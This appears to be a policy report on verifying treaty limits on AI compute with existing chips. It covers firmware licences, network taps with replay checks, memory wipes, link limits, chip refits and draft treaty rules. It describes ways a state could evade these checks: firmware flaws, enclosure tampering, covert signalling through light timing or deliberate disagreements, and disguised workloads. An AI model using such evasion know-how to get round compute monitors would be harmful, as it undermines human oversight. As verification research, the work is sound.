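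After installing the update, the owner also has to raise the minimum firmware version stored in the chip, so that the old firmware can't be reinstalled later. Raising the minimum is irreversible, so large operators will want to test the new firmware on part of their fleet first. The parties could allow a trial period, but they should count a chip as updated only after its minimum version has gone up. Attestation can prove this if the signed report includes the stored minimum as well as the running version. Petrie could not confirm that current reports include the minimum, but thinks manufacturers could add it.

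Some sites are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). Their operators could carry the firmware in on a storage device, collect the chips' identities and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator would return a licence for each chip, and the operators would carry the licences in the same way as the firmware. This works for licensing but not for location checks, which need a prompt reply from the chip. Inspectors would have to visit air-gapped sites to confirm where the chips are.

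### What the Chip Security Act would reach

The Chip Security Act is the legal requirement closest to adoption in the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would apply to any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". It would require a security mechanism that allows, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

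The wording applies to movements of chips, so whether it covers a chip already delivered depends on what happens to that chip next. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Together, the two texts would have these effects once the requirement is in force.

| Chip | Would it need a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| New chip shipped from the United States to Malaysia | Yes |
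| Chip delivered to a Malaysian company in 2024 and still in use there | No |
| The same chip, resold to another Malaysian company | Yes |
| The same chip, sent on to Thailand | Yes |
| Chip that stays in the United States | No |

The Act would therefore cover some older chips when they changed hands, which is when diversion is most likely. It would not cover most chips already in use, because large owners tend to keep their chips and many of these owners are American. The Commerce Department's rules could change the details.

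For older chips, sellers could rely on the periodic audits that the bill accepts. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could rearrange the chips beforehand.

The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious Politico account, which says Scott "signaled" support. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably pass if it stays in the text. The final wording may differ from the March version.

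Nvidia is a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade association that expressed doubt in March 2026 about whether tracking was feasible. In November, Representative Bill Foster, the co-sponsor who said that Nvidia privately disagreed, gave more detail. He said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America, which relays the interview from MIT Technology Review.

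Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's later actions support it. Within three weeks, the company was describing Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying the location of its products. That suggests tracking is technically possible on at least some chips, though it may not work against owners who try to defeat it.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. This requirement would be much closer to Petrie's design than anything in the Chip Security Act.

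### Physical attacks

A firmware update can't add a sealed enclosure or stronger circuits. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access could defeat a firmware licence, but thinks the attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Inspectors could look for signs of tampering during unannounced visits, although older chips lack packaging designed to reveal it.

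The protection this gives depends on the limit the agreement sets. To reach 10²⁷ operations in 145 days, a state would have to tamper with 100,000 H100s without ruining many of them or attracting attention. A two-week run of 10²⁴ operations takes only 1,000 H100s, which a well-equipped state laboratory might manage to tamper with. Firmware checks are therefore better suited to agreements with high limits. Flaws in the firmware are more dangerous than physical attacks, because an owner who found one could exploit it on every chip with almost no extra work.

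### Why rival states would not trust these checks

Under export controls, one government sets the rules and has authority over the chipmaker. The foreign owner does not have to trust either of them. In a treaty, each side has to believe the results and believe that the other cannot use the mechanism against it.

Sharing the licensing key does not solve this. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If either signature were enough, each government could license its own chips without limit. Giving neutral states the deciding votes would avoid both problems, but the United States and China would then have to let other countries decide whether their data centres could run.

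The key that signs firmware is harder to share, because existing chips accept only updates signed by their manufacturer. Nvidia could sign one version that ignores licences for use in American data centres and another that disables chips in China. Even if Nvidia didn't want to, the US government could pressure it, and China would have no reliable way to rule this out. The two sides could inspect the source code together, build the firmware separately and check that the results match. Attestation could then show that each chip runs the approved version, but attestation also relies on Nvidia's keys. The United States would have the same worries about Huawei's chips.

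China has already raised such suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The following month, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips (quoted in Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). Although the devices were in the shipments rather than the chips, the report gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. When Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

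An American update that let a regulator stop chips in China would add the kind of function the Chinese regulator had asked about. Chinese owners could refuse the update and keep their current firmware. Threatening to cut off future supplies would have little effect, because they already can't buy Nvidia's best chips and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Location checks would be somewhat easier to share. Each side could run its own landmarks and measure the delays itself, so it would have to trust only the chip's key. Inspectors could record the public half of that key when they saw the chip during the census, which would remove the need for a certificate from Nvidia. They would still have to consider whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the private half.

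Each government could also use updates to police its own companies. The United States, for example, could require a firmware licence on chips in American data centres and withdraw it from a company that exceeded the treaty's limit. This would make violations by private companies less likely, but China would not accept it as proof of American compliance. To check each other, the two governments would need evidence from equipment that is outside the chip and that both could inspect.

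## Fitting monitoring equipment around existing servers

Equipment outside a chip can copy the data that passes between servers, test what their memory holds or slow their connections. This works even if nobody trusts the chip's keys and firmware. The most complete plan for using such equipment between rival states is Cankaya's 2026 working paper, a draft published to get corrections from specialists. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government secretly working with all its companies to break the rules and the verifier is a government that wants to steal the prover's models.

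In this plan, devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving each group of servers. The verifier receives only short codes computed from the traffic, and the prover later has to account for a random sample of that traffic. This works only if the servers have no other way to communicate, so guards or cameras would monitor who enters the data centre and what they touch, and sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals. The plan does not cover chips the prover never declared, so it still needs a census.

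### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs in a monitored data centre.

1. The question arrives by optical fibre at a pod, which here means up to a few hundred chips joined by fast links. The answer goes back over the same fibre as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. A tap on the fibre copies everything that passes. Its circuits are fixed and can't interpret the contents, so it doesn't know where the question begins or ends. It simply computes a hash of each group of data packets.
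3. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier as commitments. The verifier can't work out the traffic from them, but if the prover later presents different traffic, the hashes won't match.
4. The prover receives an identical copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic. This confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and keeps a list of what each run of hashes contains, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
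6. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The challenge travels over a one-way link to a set of isolated computers inside the prover's site.
7. The prover gives these computers the original traffic, the model and a record of how the computation ran. They check the traffic against the hashes, run the model on the question again and compare the new answer with the old one.
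8. If the answers match, the computers check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list. The verifier learns only the outcome, which is normally a list of the hashes that passed.

The prover fails outright if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. A different answer in step 7 is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false record, a hidden workload or a technical fault. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit, and the resulting error can look like cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such fault as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. Before relying on the system, the parties would have to measure its normal rate of false alarms and agree on how to investigate them.

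Checking after the fact lets the verifier return to old records with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. It also requires the prover to keep a lot of data. One estimate puts the text entering a rack of 100 H100-equivalents at about 20 kilobytes a second, or about 630 gigabytes a year. Even if other traffic made the total a hundred times larger, the resulting 63 terabytes would fit on a few large hard drives.

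### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises against trying to build the obvious alternative, a monitoring chip that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

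Cankaya's plan instead has each side trust its own chips. The isolated computers form at least three small clusters, with one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Together they may take up only three server racks. The clusters come from separate supply chains and receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if all their results match. The prover would therefore have to corrupt the verifier's own cluster to hide a violation, and the verifier could steal a model only by smuggling it out in a message that the prover can read and compare with its own result.

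Both sides need to trust only a few optical parts that contain no electronics. A fibre splitter, for instance, can be two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The splitters give each side an identical copy of every message, and one-way links keep data from flowing back.

A device could still be rigged to hide information in the timing or colour of its light. The prover therefore converts each outgoing message to an electrical signal and back to light, then sends it on in batches or at random moments. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover's converter, so another splitter sends a copy of the final message back to the verifier's device, which checks it.

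The verifier's cluster could still leak information by disagreeing on purpose, with each disagreement revealing one bit. That is too slow to steal a 100-gigabyte model, but 256 deliberate disagreements could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The parties would have to limit the number of disagreements and investigate any cluster that exceeded the limit.

The verifier also needs fast AI chips to rerun large models, but may not have any it trusts. Cankaya proposes using ordinary chips controlled by a small trusted device. The device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't simply copy it. China could, in principle, use Nvidia chips this way to check American work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about backdoors in such chips and suggest that the prover also convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware.

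### Why replay needs a record of the order of operations

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on how they divide up the work, and a small difference in a total can eventually change a word in the model's answer.

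An exact replay therefore needs a record of everything that affects the order. Cankaya lists the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests the chips processed together). The record is small because only the batch size changes during inference, and it is a single number. The prover would also have to avoid software in which the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

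With this record, a different kind of processor can imitate the original order and reproduce the answer bit for bit. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a small open model, Qwen3 4B, using an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic. The emulator is not yet efficient, and one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating AI chips can take about 10,000 times the resources of running them. Even that might be practical for small samples. At that rate, replaying 3,000 requests would take the same resources as serving 30 million. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so the replays would add less than 0.2% to its daily workload.

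An exact match matters because a cheater can hide information in any difference the verifier tolerates. But even an exact match proves only that the declared program produces the declared output. A prover could write deceptive code or choose unusual data to make a forbidden workload look like a permitted one. Baker and colleagues list further checks that would make this harder, such as random initial settings for a training run and tests of whether a model has memorised the data supposedly used last in its training. They note that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments and that new attacks remain possible.

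### How many records the verifier has to check

The formula for picking chips from a census also applies to records of computation. If 0.1% of the records are non-compliant and checking one of them always reveals the violation, the chance that 3,000 random checks find no violations is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. After 3,000 checks with no violations found, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records are non-compliant.

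As with the census, this holds for a fleet of any size, but the computing power that could escape notice grows with the fleet. In a fleet of one million H100s, 0.1% of the work equals the full-time use of 1,000 chips, which would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. In a fleet of 20 million, the same share could reach 10²⁷ in two years. Large owners should therefore face more checks than the formula requires. The verifier should also weight its picks by the computation behind each record, because otherwise it could miss a few very large violations among many small requests.

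Cankaya explicitly assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one. If each check had only a 50% chance of doing so, 3,000 clean results would support a limit of 0.2%, and it would take 6,000 to get back to 0.1%. False alarms also raise the limit, to about 0.16% if one of the 3,000 checks fails and the parties can't explain why. If 3,000 checks come back clean every day for a month, the total of 90,000 lowers the limit on the average share for that month to about 0.003%.

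If the isolated computers are too hard to secure, Cankaya's fallback is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. The prover could then run the checks on its own machines. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 A100s. Cankaya's scaling rule implies 280 for a model 100 times as large, a small fraction of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of chips. But the proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so they can't confirm an exact match.

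### Testing and wiping memory

Taps record what moves between servers, but a server could hold a forbidden model in its memory without sending it anywhere. To test for this, the verifier can use a memory challenge, which asks for a random piece of the data that the server is supposed to hold and times the reply. A server can read its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds even on a very fast network, and reading it from a solid-state drive takes several thousand. A late reply therefore suggests that the data was somewhere else.

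The verifier can use the same test to check that a server has nothing hidden in its memory. It fills the memory with random data, which the server can't compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the server is storing something else there, some of the random data will be missing. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a one-gigabyte model hidden in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The model would displace only 0.005% of the random data, so by the sampling formula the verifier would need about 58,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it, which computers can easily handle.

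A successful wipe also erases whatever was in memory, including any progress from secret training. The operator then reloads the approved model. Cankaya estimates that filling a whole pod's main memory takes tens of minutes and that filling solid-state drives takes hours. A 20-minute wipe would take up 1.4% of a pod's working time if done daily and a third if done hourly.

Clymer suspects that wipes may be impractical, because a verifier would have to account for more than 99.99% of a rack's memory and may not know about every small store of data inside the hardware. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a timing test using a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Most successful tests used a probe very close to the memory, which for a large fleet could mean one device per server.

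### Inference pods and training clusters

This equipment is easiest to use on a pod that serves a finished model. The chips inside exchange enormous amounts of data, but only text and occasional files need to cross the pod's boundary. A cluster that trains a model is harder because its pods must keep sharing gradients, the corrections that each group of chips calculates for the model's weights.

Scher and Thiergart compared the data rates needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in pods of 128 H100s. The model has 405 billion weights, and the gradient for each weight takes two bytes, so a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. During training, each pod had to send and receive a full set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, they estimated that a pod of the same size would need at most 85 kilobytes a second,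 about 1.5 million times less.

To monitor training, Cankaya suggests that the parties could either draw the boundary around the whole cluster, which may contain 100,000 chips, or tap the fast links inside it and record only random samples. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on the links between servers would have to handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps on individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry terabytes a second and are often proprietary or packaged with the chip. Adding these taps would hardly be a retrofit, because manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware beside the chip.

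Even with good recordings, the verifier would have to work out what program the cluster was running, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. And if the chips encrypt the data they exchange, a tap records nothing useful unless the owner shares the keys with computers that the owner helps to guard. The owner could instead switch off confidential computing during normal work, but that would remove a protection some customers want.

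### The cost and the number of devices

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets. Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error may require one sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

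Whether the two views conflict depends on where the devices are installed. The table applies Cankaya's targets to one million H100s, using the 2023 cost of $40,000 per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server and network.

| One device for every | Devices needed | Budget per device at 1% | Budget per device at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1,000,000 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Server of 8 chips | 125,000 | $3,200 | $32,000 |
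| Pod of 256 chips | 3,900 | $102,000 | $1 million |

A budget of $100,000 per pod leaves room for several good taps and a share of the other equipment. A budget of $400 per chip seems unlikely to cover a device that can record one of the fastest data links in existence. The 1% target is therefore plausible for inference pods but very doubtful for taps on every chip. Tapping every chip would also take much longer. Fitting one device to each of the 20.7 million chips sold by late 2025 within six months would require about 115,000 installations a day, compared with about 450 a day for pods of 256 chips.

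Besides the taps, the budget has to cover the isolated computers, guards, cameras and protection against hidden signals. Cankaya regards radio and power lines as the most serious hidden channels and would add jammers and filters, aiming to keep secret communication below a few kilobits a second. Military-grade power filters exist, but manufacturers produce them in small numbers and assemble them mostly by hand.

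Cankaya's estimate for taps at the pod boundary also assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the text that users exchange with the models. There are no public measurements of that ratio, but a company could measure it by logging its own traffic for a few weeks. This would be one of the cheapest ways to improve the cost estimate.

Baker and colleagues suggest a cheaper option for owners who can't fit taps everywhere. Sensors could measure the power use of chips or whole racks, and the verifier would check whether the declared work accounts for it. A rack that draws more power than its declared work should need, or seems to take too long to finish it, may also be doing undeclared work. Using one sensor per rack rather than one per chip would require far fewer devices but leave a larger margin of error. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate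 a small share of undeclared computing.

### What existing hardware can verify

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
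| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states can verify today mostly resemble older treaties on technology and resources, and verifying them does not require knowing what a chip computes. Limits on training belong to the fourth row. They can still cover existing chips, because Harack and colleagues describe two ways to verify rules on computation, and neither requires a new AI chip.

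One approach uses the confidential computing already built into some leading chips to produce the commitments. This could quickly cover an important part of the world's computing power. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but those parties were cooperating. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features, which suggests that a determined state would find more.

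The other way is to add equipment to the network that commits to all traffic, much as in Cankaya's plan. Harack and colleagues think that states could design, build and install equipment outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work, partly because it doesn't need the most advanced factories. The five years in the table is much longer, but it covers a whole working system, including a secure place for the checks and political agreement on how to run it.

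The two plans differ on where the checks should happen. Harack and colleagues would send encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya would prefer to keep confidential data at the prover's site, even when encrypted, but recognises that every extra auditing room is another place that could leak. A company with two or three huge sites could reasonably have a room at each. For an owner with dozens of small sites, a shared centre would probably be easier to protect.

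### Limiting the links between servers

A simpler method slows large training runs without inspecting any data. Since training needs much more communication than inference, the parties could allow fast links within each pod and only very slow ones between pods. Inspectors, aided by cameras, would check the cables and switches without needing to see the owner's models or code.

Scher and Thiergart propose an illustrative bandwidth limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction for a pod of 128 H100s. They arrived at it in three steps.

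1. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs 131 gigabytes a second, as calculated above.
2. Methods for training across distant sites could reduce this a great deal. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which lowers the requirement 10,000 times to about 13 megabytes a second.
3. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second is about 100 times lower still, so even efficient training would take roughly 100 times as long. It remains above the 85 kilobytes a second that they allow for inference.

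Clymer reaches a similar figure from different data. He divides an earlier Google figure of 480 trillion tokens a month among the roughly three million H100-equivalents the company had in late 2025, to get about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100. Clymer therefore regards 100 kilobytes a second as close to the lowest limit possible without disrupting today's text services. Image and video generation would need higher limits and more supervision.

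At 125 kilobytes a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. To avoid this delay, Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would have to confirm that only an approved model was transferred during that time, so even this simple method would need some way to check data.

Link limits have been rated highly feasible, with an estimated development time of under two years. They suit old chips because owners keep their hardware and lose little if they only serve models. The limits are also easy to reverse, which makes them more acceptable to the owner but less reassuring to the other side. A state that left the agreement could reconnect its clusters far faster than it could buy new ones.

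### How much link limits would slow training

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that link limits would become much less effective if developers came to use most of their training computation to generate data with a model. Clymer argues that reinforcement learning already works largely this way. A model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones, and making the attempts is a form of inference. A developer could run the attempts on monitored servers and use a small number of undeclared chips for the rest of the training.

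Clymer assumes that a state could hide 5% of its computing power, noting that intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden military equipment with a median error of about 15%. Under that assumption, Clymer concludes that slow links and the replay methods in current prototypes would hardly slow training. This is a more convincing guide to present conditions than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart calculated for a different kind of training. It also makes the census more important, because evasion becomes harder when a state can hide fewer chips.

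According to Clymer's analysis, any one of three stronger measures would probably make training with current methods impractical. The first row of the table refers to checking that the declared work uses nearly all of a server's computing capacity or memory.

| Measure | Level needed | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing capacity or memory | Over 95% of computation | No robust demonstration |
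| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Tens of minutes for one wipe of a pod, by Cankaya's estimate |
| Replay of outputs | Less than 0.01% of output traffic left unexplained | About 1% in the prototypes Clymer considered |

Clymer knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. Memory wipes look the least promising, because a pod can't wipe its memory every few minutes if each wipe takes tens of minutes. Replay has better prospects. If Cankaya's exact method works for large models as it does for a small one, it should eliminate nearly all of the unexplained 1%, though the prover would also have to make the rest of its network traffic reproducible.

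In a later, more optimistic note, Clymer judged that developers could produce these measures at short notice and that some prototypes would appear within months. Clymer considers replay and the memory version of the accounting check the most workable. Even so, the measures may work only temporarily. Clymer estimates that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that avoid them, and perhaps much less if AI systems did the research. A year could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare something more durable.

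### What has been built

Much of the equipment is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, time and record trading traffic. Telephone and internet companies use similar equipment for lawful wiretaps. An agreement would need versions that can withstand attacks by a state, and those are at a much earlier stage of development. The table is based mainly on Cankaya's account of earlier and current work.

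| Part of the system | Built or tested | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Taps that rivals could both accept | A published design in which distrustful processors check each other's hashes | Build and attack a working device |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A reprogrammed commercial switch, from 2020 | Make a version with fixed circuits |
| Exact replay | Cankaya's emulator for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 2026 | Make it fast enough for large models |
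| Approximate replay | DiFR, a 2025 method that checks outputs statistically | Reduce the differences it has to tolerate |
| Memory wipes | First experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design | Wipe a full pod reliably |
| Isolated auditing computers | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | Build one for AI, and find safe ways to power and install it |
| Automated inspectors | A demonstration in which a Claude model told training from inference using power, memory and temperature readings | Make them resistant to deliberate deception |
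| Limits on links | Ordinary slow network connections | Make a switch whose setting inspectors can verify |

Amodo Design is also testing whether simple glass splitters work on the very fast fibres inside training clusters. A splitter diverts some of the light, which may leave the receiver with too weak a signal. If the splitters work, the parties could sample training traffic with cheap parts that both can inspect. If they don't, cheap taps may work only on the slower links around pods, and training clusters would need more expensive equipment.

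No public trial appears to have combined these parts into a complete system. A first trial would need only one inference pod, and a willing company could run it before any treaty. It could measure what negotiators most lack: the false-alarm rate, the cost and the share of traffic that replay can account for. It should also give outside teams time to attack the equipment. Cankaya warns that a state could build a replica and practise on it in secret, then use only attacks that had already worked many times on the replica.

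## Recalling, relocating, exchanging or destroying existing chips

Taps and link limits neither alter chips nor move them. If the parties can get hold of the chips, they can refit them with verification features, move them to supervised sites, trade them for newer ones or destroy them. These options depend on a census to find the chips, so they cannot cover chips that stay hidden.

### Refitting chips with a guarantee processor

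*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers could add a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to hardware already in use. The processor needs a connection that lets it observe the chip's work, and existing servers have three suitable places for one.

| Place | What the processor could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare expansion slot | The chip's memory | An owner might falsify the data on its way through other components |
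| Network card | Traffic between the server and the rest of the cluster, and the chip's memory | Large cloud companies use custom network equipment that is costly to replace |
| Server management module | Power use, and perhaps the chip's memory | It is off the main data path, so it is easier to deceive |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for outside developers. Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which shows that another maker's card can work there. But data that chips in the same server exchange directly does not pass through the card. An H100 can move about 900 gigabytes a second over those direct links and only 128 over the route to the wider network. The guarantee processor would have to read the chip's memory to get information about the direct traffic, and when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked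 outside devices from reading that memory. A refit would therefore probably need Nvidia's help.

The enclosure has to keep the owner away from the chip while letting out its heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a B200. A cover between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. A cover around both needs openings for air or coolant, which an attacker could also use. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through the enclosure wall to a second loop.

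An enclosure around a whole server or rack is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each type of chip. It also reduces the computation needed for encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to the wider network would take computation equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for its direct links to other chips and 11% for its memory traffic.

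The disadvantage of a large enclosure is that repair crews can't open it freely. If 1% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 48% chance (0.99⁷²) of getting through a year without a failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in more chips than the owner needs. At that failure rate, a rack would lose three or four chips in five years, so an owner who needed only 64 would rarely have to open it. Relying on spare chips would be harder with Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid, because one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

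If inspectors only want to check past use, seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough. To enforce future limits, the enclosure must also disable the chip when someone breaks in. One method suited to a refit uses charged capacitors to send a destructive voltage through the chip. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

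### The cost and speed of a recall

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable extra cost would be 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations require the features, and 20% with high-level political support. At the earlier cost of $40,000 per H100, that is $400 to $800, $2,000 and $8,000 per chip, respectively. For an eight-chip server, 5% would be $16,000, which seems enough for a special network card and a simple enclosure, but nobody has published a price for either.

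Lost working time could cost more than the parts. At the September 2026 rent of $2.75 an hour, an owner loses about $2,800 if an H100 spends six weeks travelling to a factory and back, but only $66 if technicians refit it on site in a day. Large owners should therefore have the work done at their own data centres. Inspectors would check each chip's serial number, examine the board for earlier tampering, watch the technicians seal the enclosure and record the new device's public key.

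Estimates of how long this would take are fairly close to one another, but all of them depend on engineering that nobody has finished.

- Petrie and Aarne expect a tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years, and a complete system to reach data centres in two to four years if it is easy to integrate. If it isn't, they expect deployment to wait until chip designers build the features into new models, which would leave existing chips out.
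- Scher and Thiergart think one version of flexHEG could be ready for refitting after less than two years of design and testing. They rate the feasibility of tamper-proofing as medium, with one to five years of development, and say that some approaches would work on existing chips. They rate unique chip identities as highly feasible within one to three years.
- The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows two to five years for developing secure mechanisms and a further one to two for refitting chips that the parties already track.

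Refitting is most valuable under an agreement that slows or stops production, because existing chips would then provide most of the world's computing power for many years.

Aarne and Petrie say only that "some fraction" of existing chips could "hopefully" be recalled and refitted, and the practical difficulties support their caution. Each type of board may need its own design, and an older chip may not earn enough in its remaining life to justify the work. An attacker could also separate added equipment from a chip more easily than circuits built into it. Owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to answer a recall. The best candidates for refitting are therefore large, uniform fleets, where one design could cover hundreds of thousands of chips. If a company reports a sudden rise in broken chips just before its refit date, inspectors should suspect that it is withholding working ones.

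### The draft treaty's rules for moving chips

The parties could supervise unmodified chips sooner by gathering them at sites where inspectors can watch them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes this step. That proposal is a later version of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, with mostly the same terms.

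Both versions apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, defines chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, and so is a single rack of 72 Blackwells. The definition uses 16-bit performance, so its H100-equivalents can differ somewhat from the usual 8-bit ones.

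The threshold matches the draft's training limits. The draft requires states to report training runs above 10²² operations and bans runs above 10²⁴. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one. They cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would rarely own a covered cluster.

The original draft sets out the following procedure, under a new international agency.

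1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state finds its covered clusters and brings them into declared facilities. It also gives the agency a register of the chips' types, locations, serial numbers and network connections, and updates it at least every 90 days.
2. States give the agency at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and a transfer can go ahead only if inspectors have had the chance to watch it.
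3. The agency monitors the chips' use continuously. It can use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work, and it can limit the speed of the chips or their links.
4. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and the agency keeps checking that they stay off.

Smaller sets can remain outside the declared facilities, so an owner might try to split up a covered cluster. If seven sets of 16 H100s could work together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in just over four months at the 40% rate used earlier. The draft therefore bans splitting clusters, or rotating chips between sites, to avoid monitoring. The later version also limits memory to make it harder to train a model across many small sets.

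### Why small holdings should move and large sites should stay

A data centre with 100,000 chips already has the power, cooling and guards it needs, and intelligence agencies probably know where it is. Moving its chips would cost a great deal and make them barely easier to inspect. Under the draft, such a site can stay in private hands if it is monitored. The later version allows sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to become monitored facilities in place if they can be made secure, and requires clusters with fewer than 1,000 to move to shared monitored facilities. Neither rule covers sites between these sizes.

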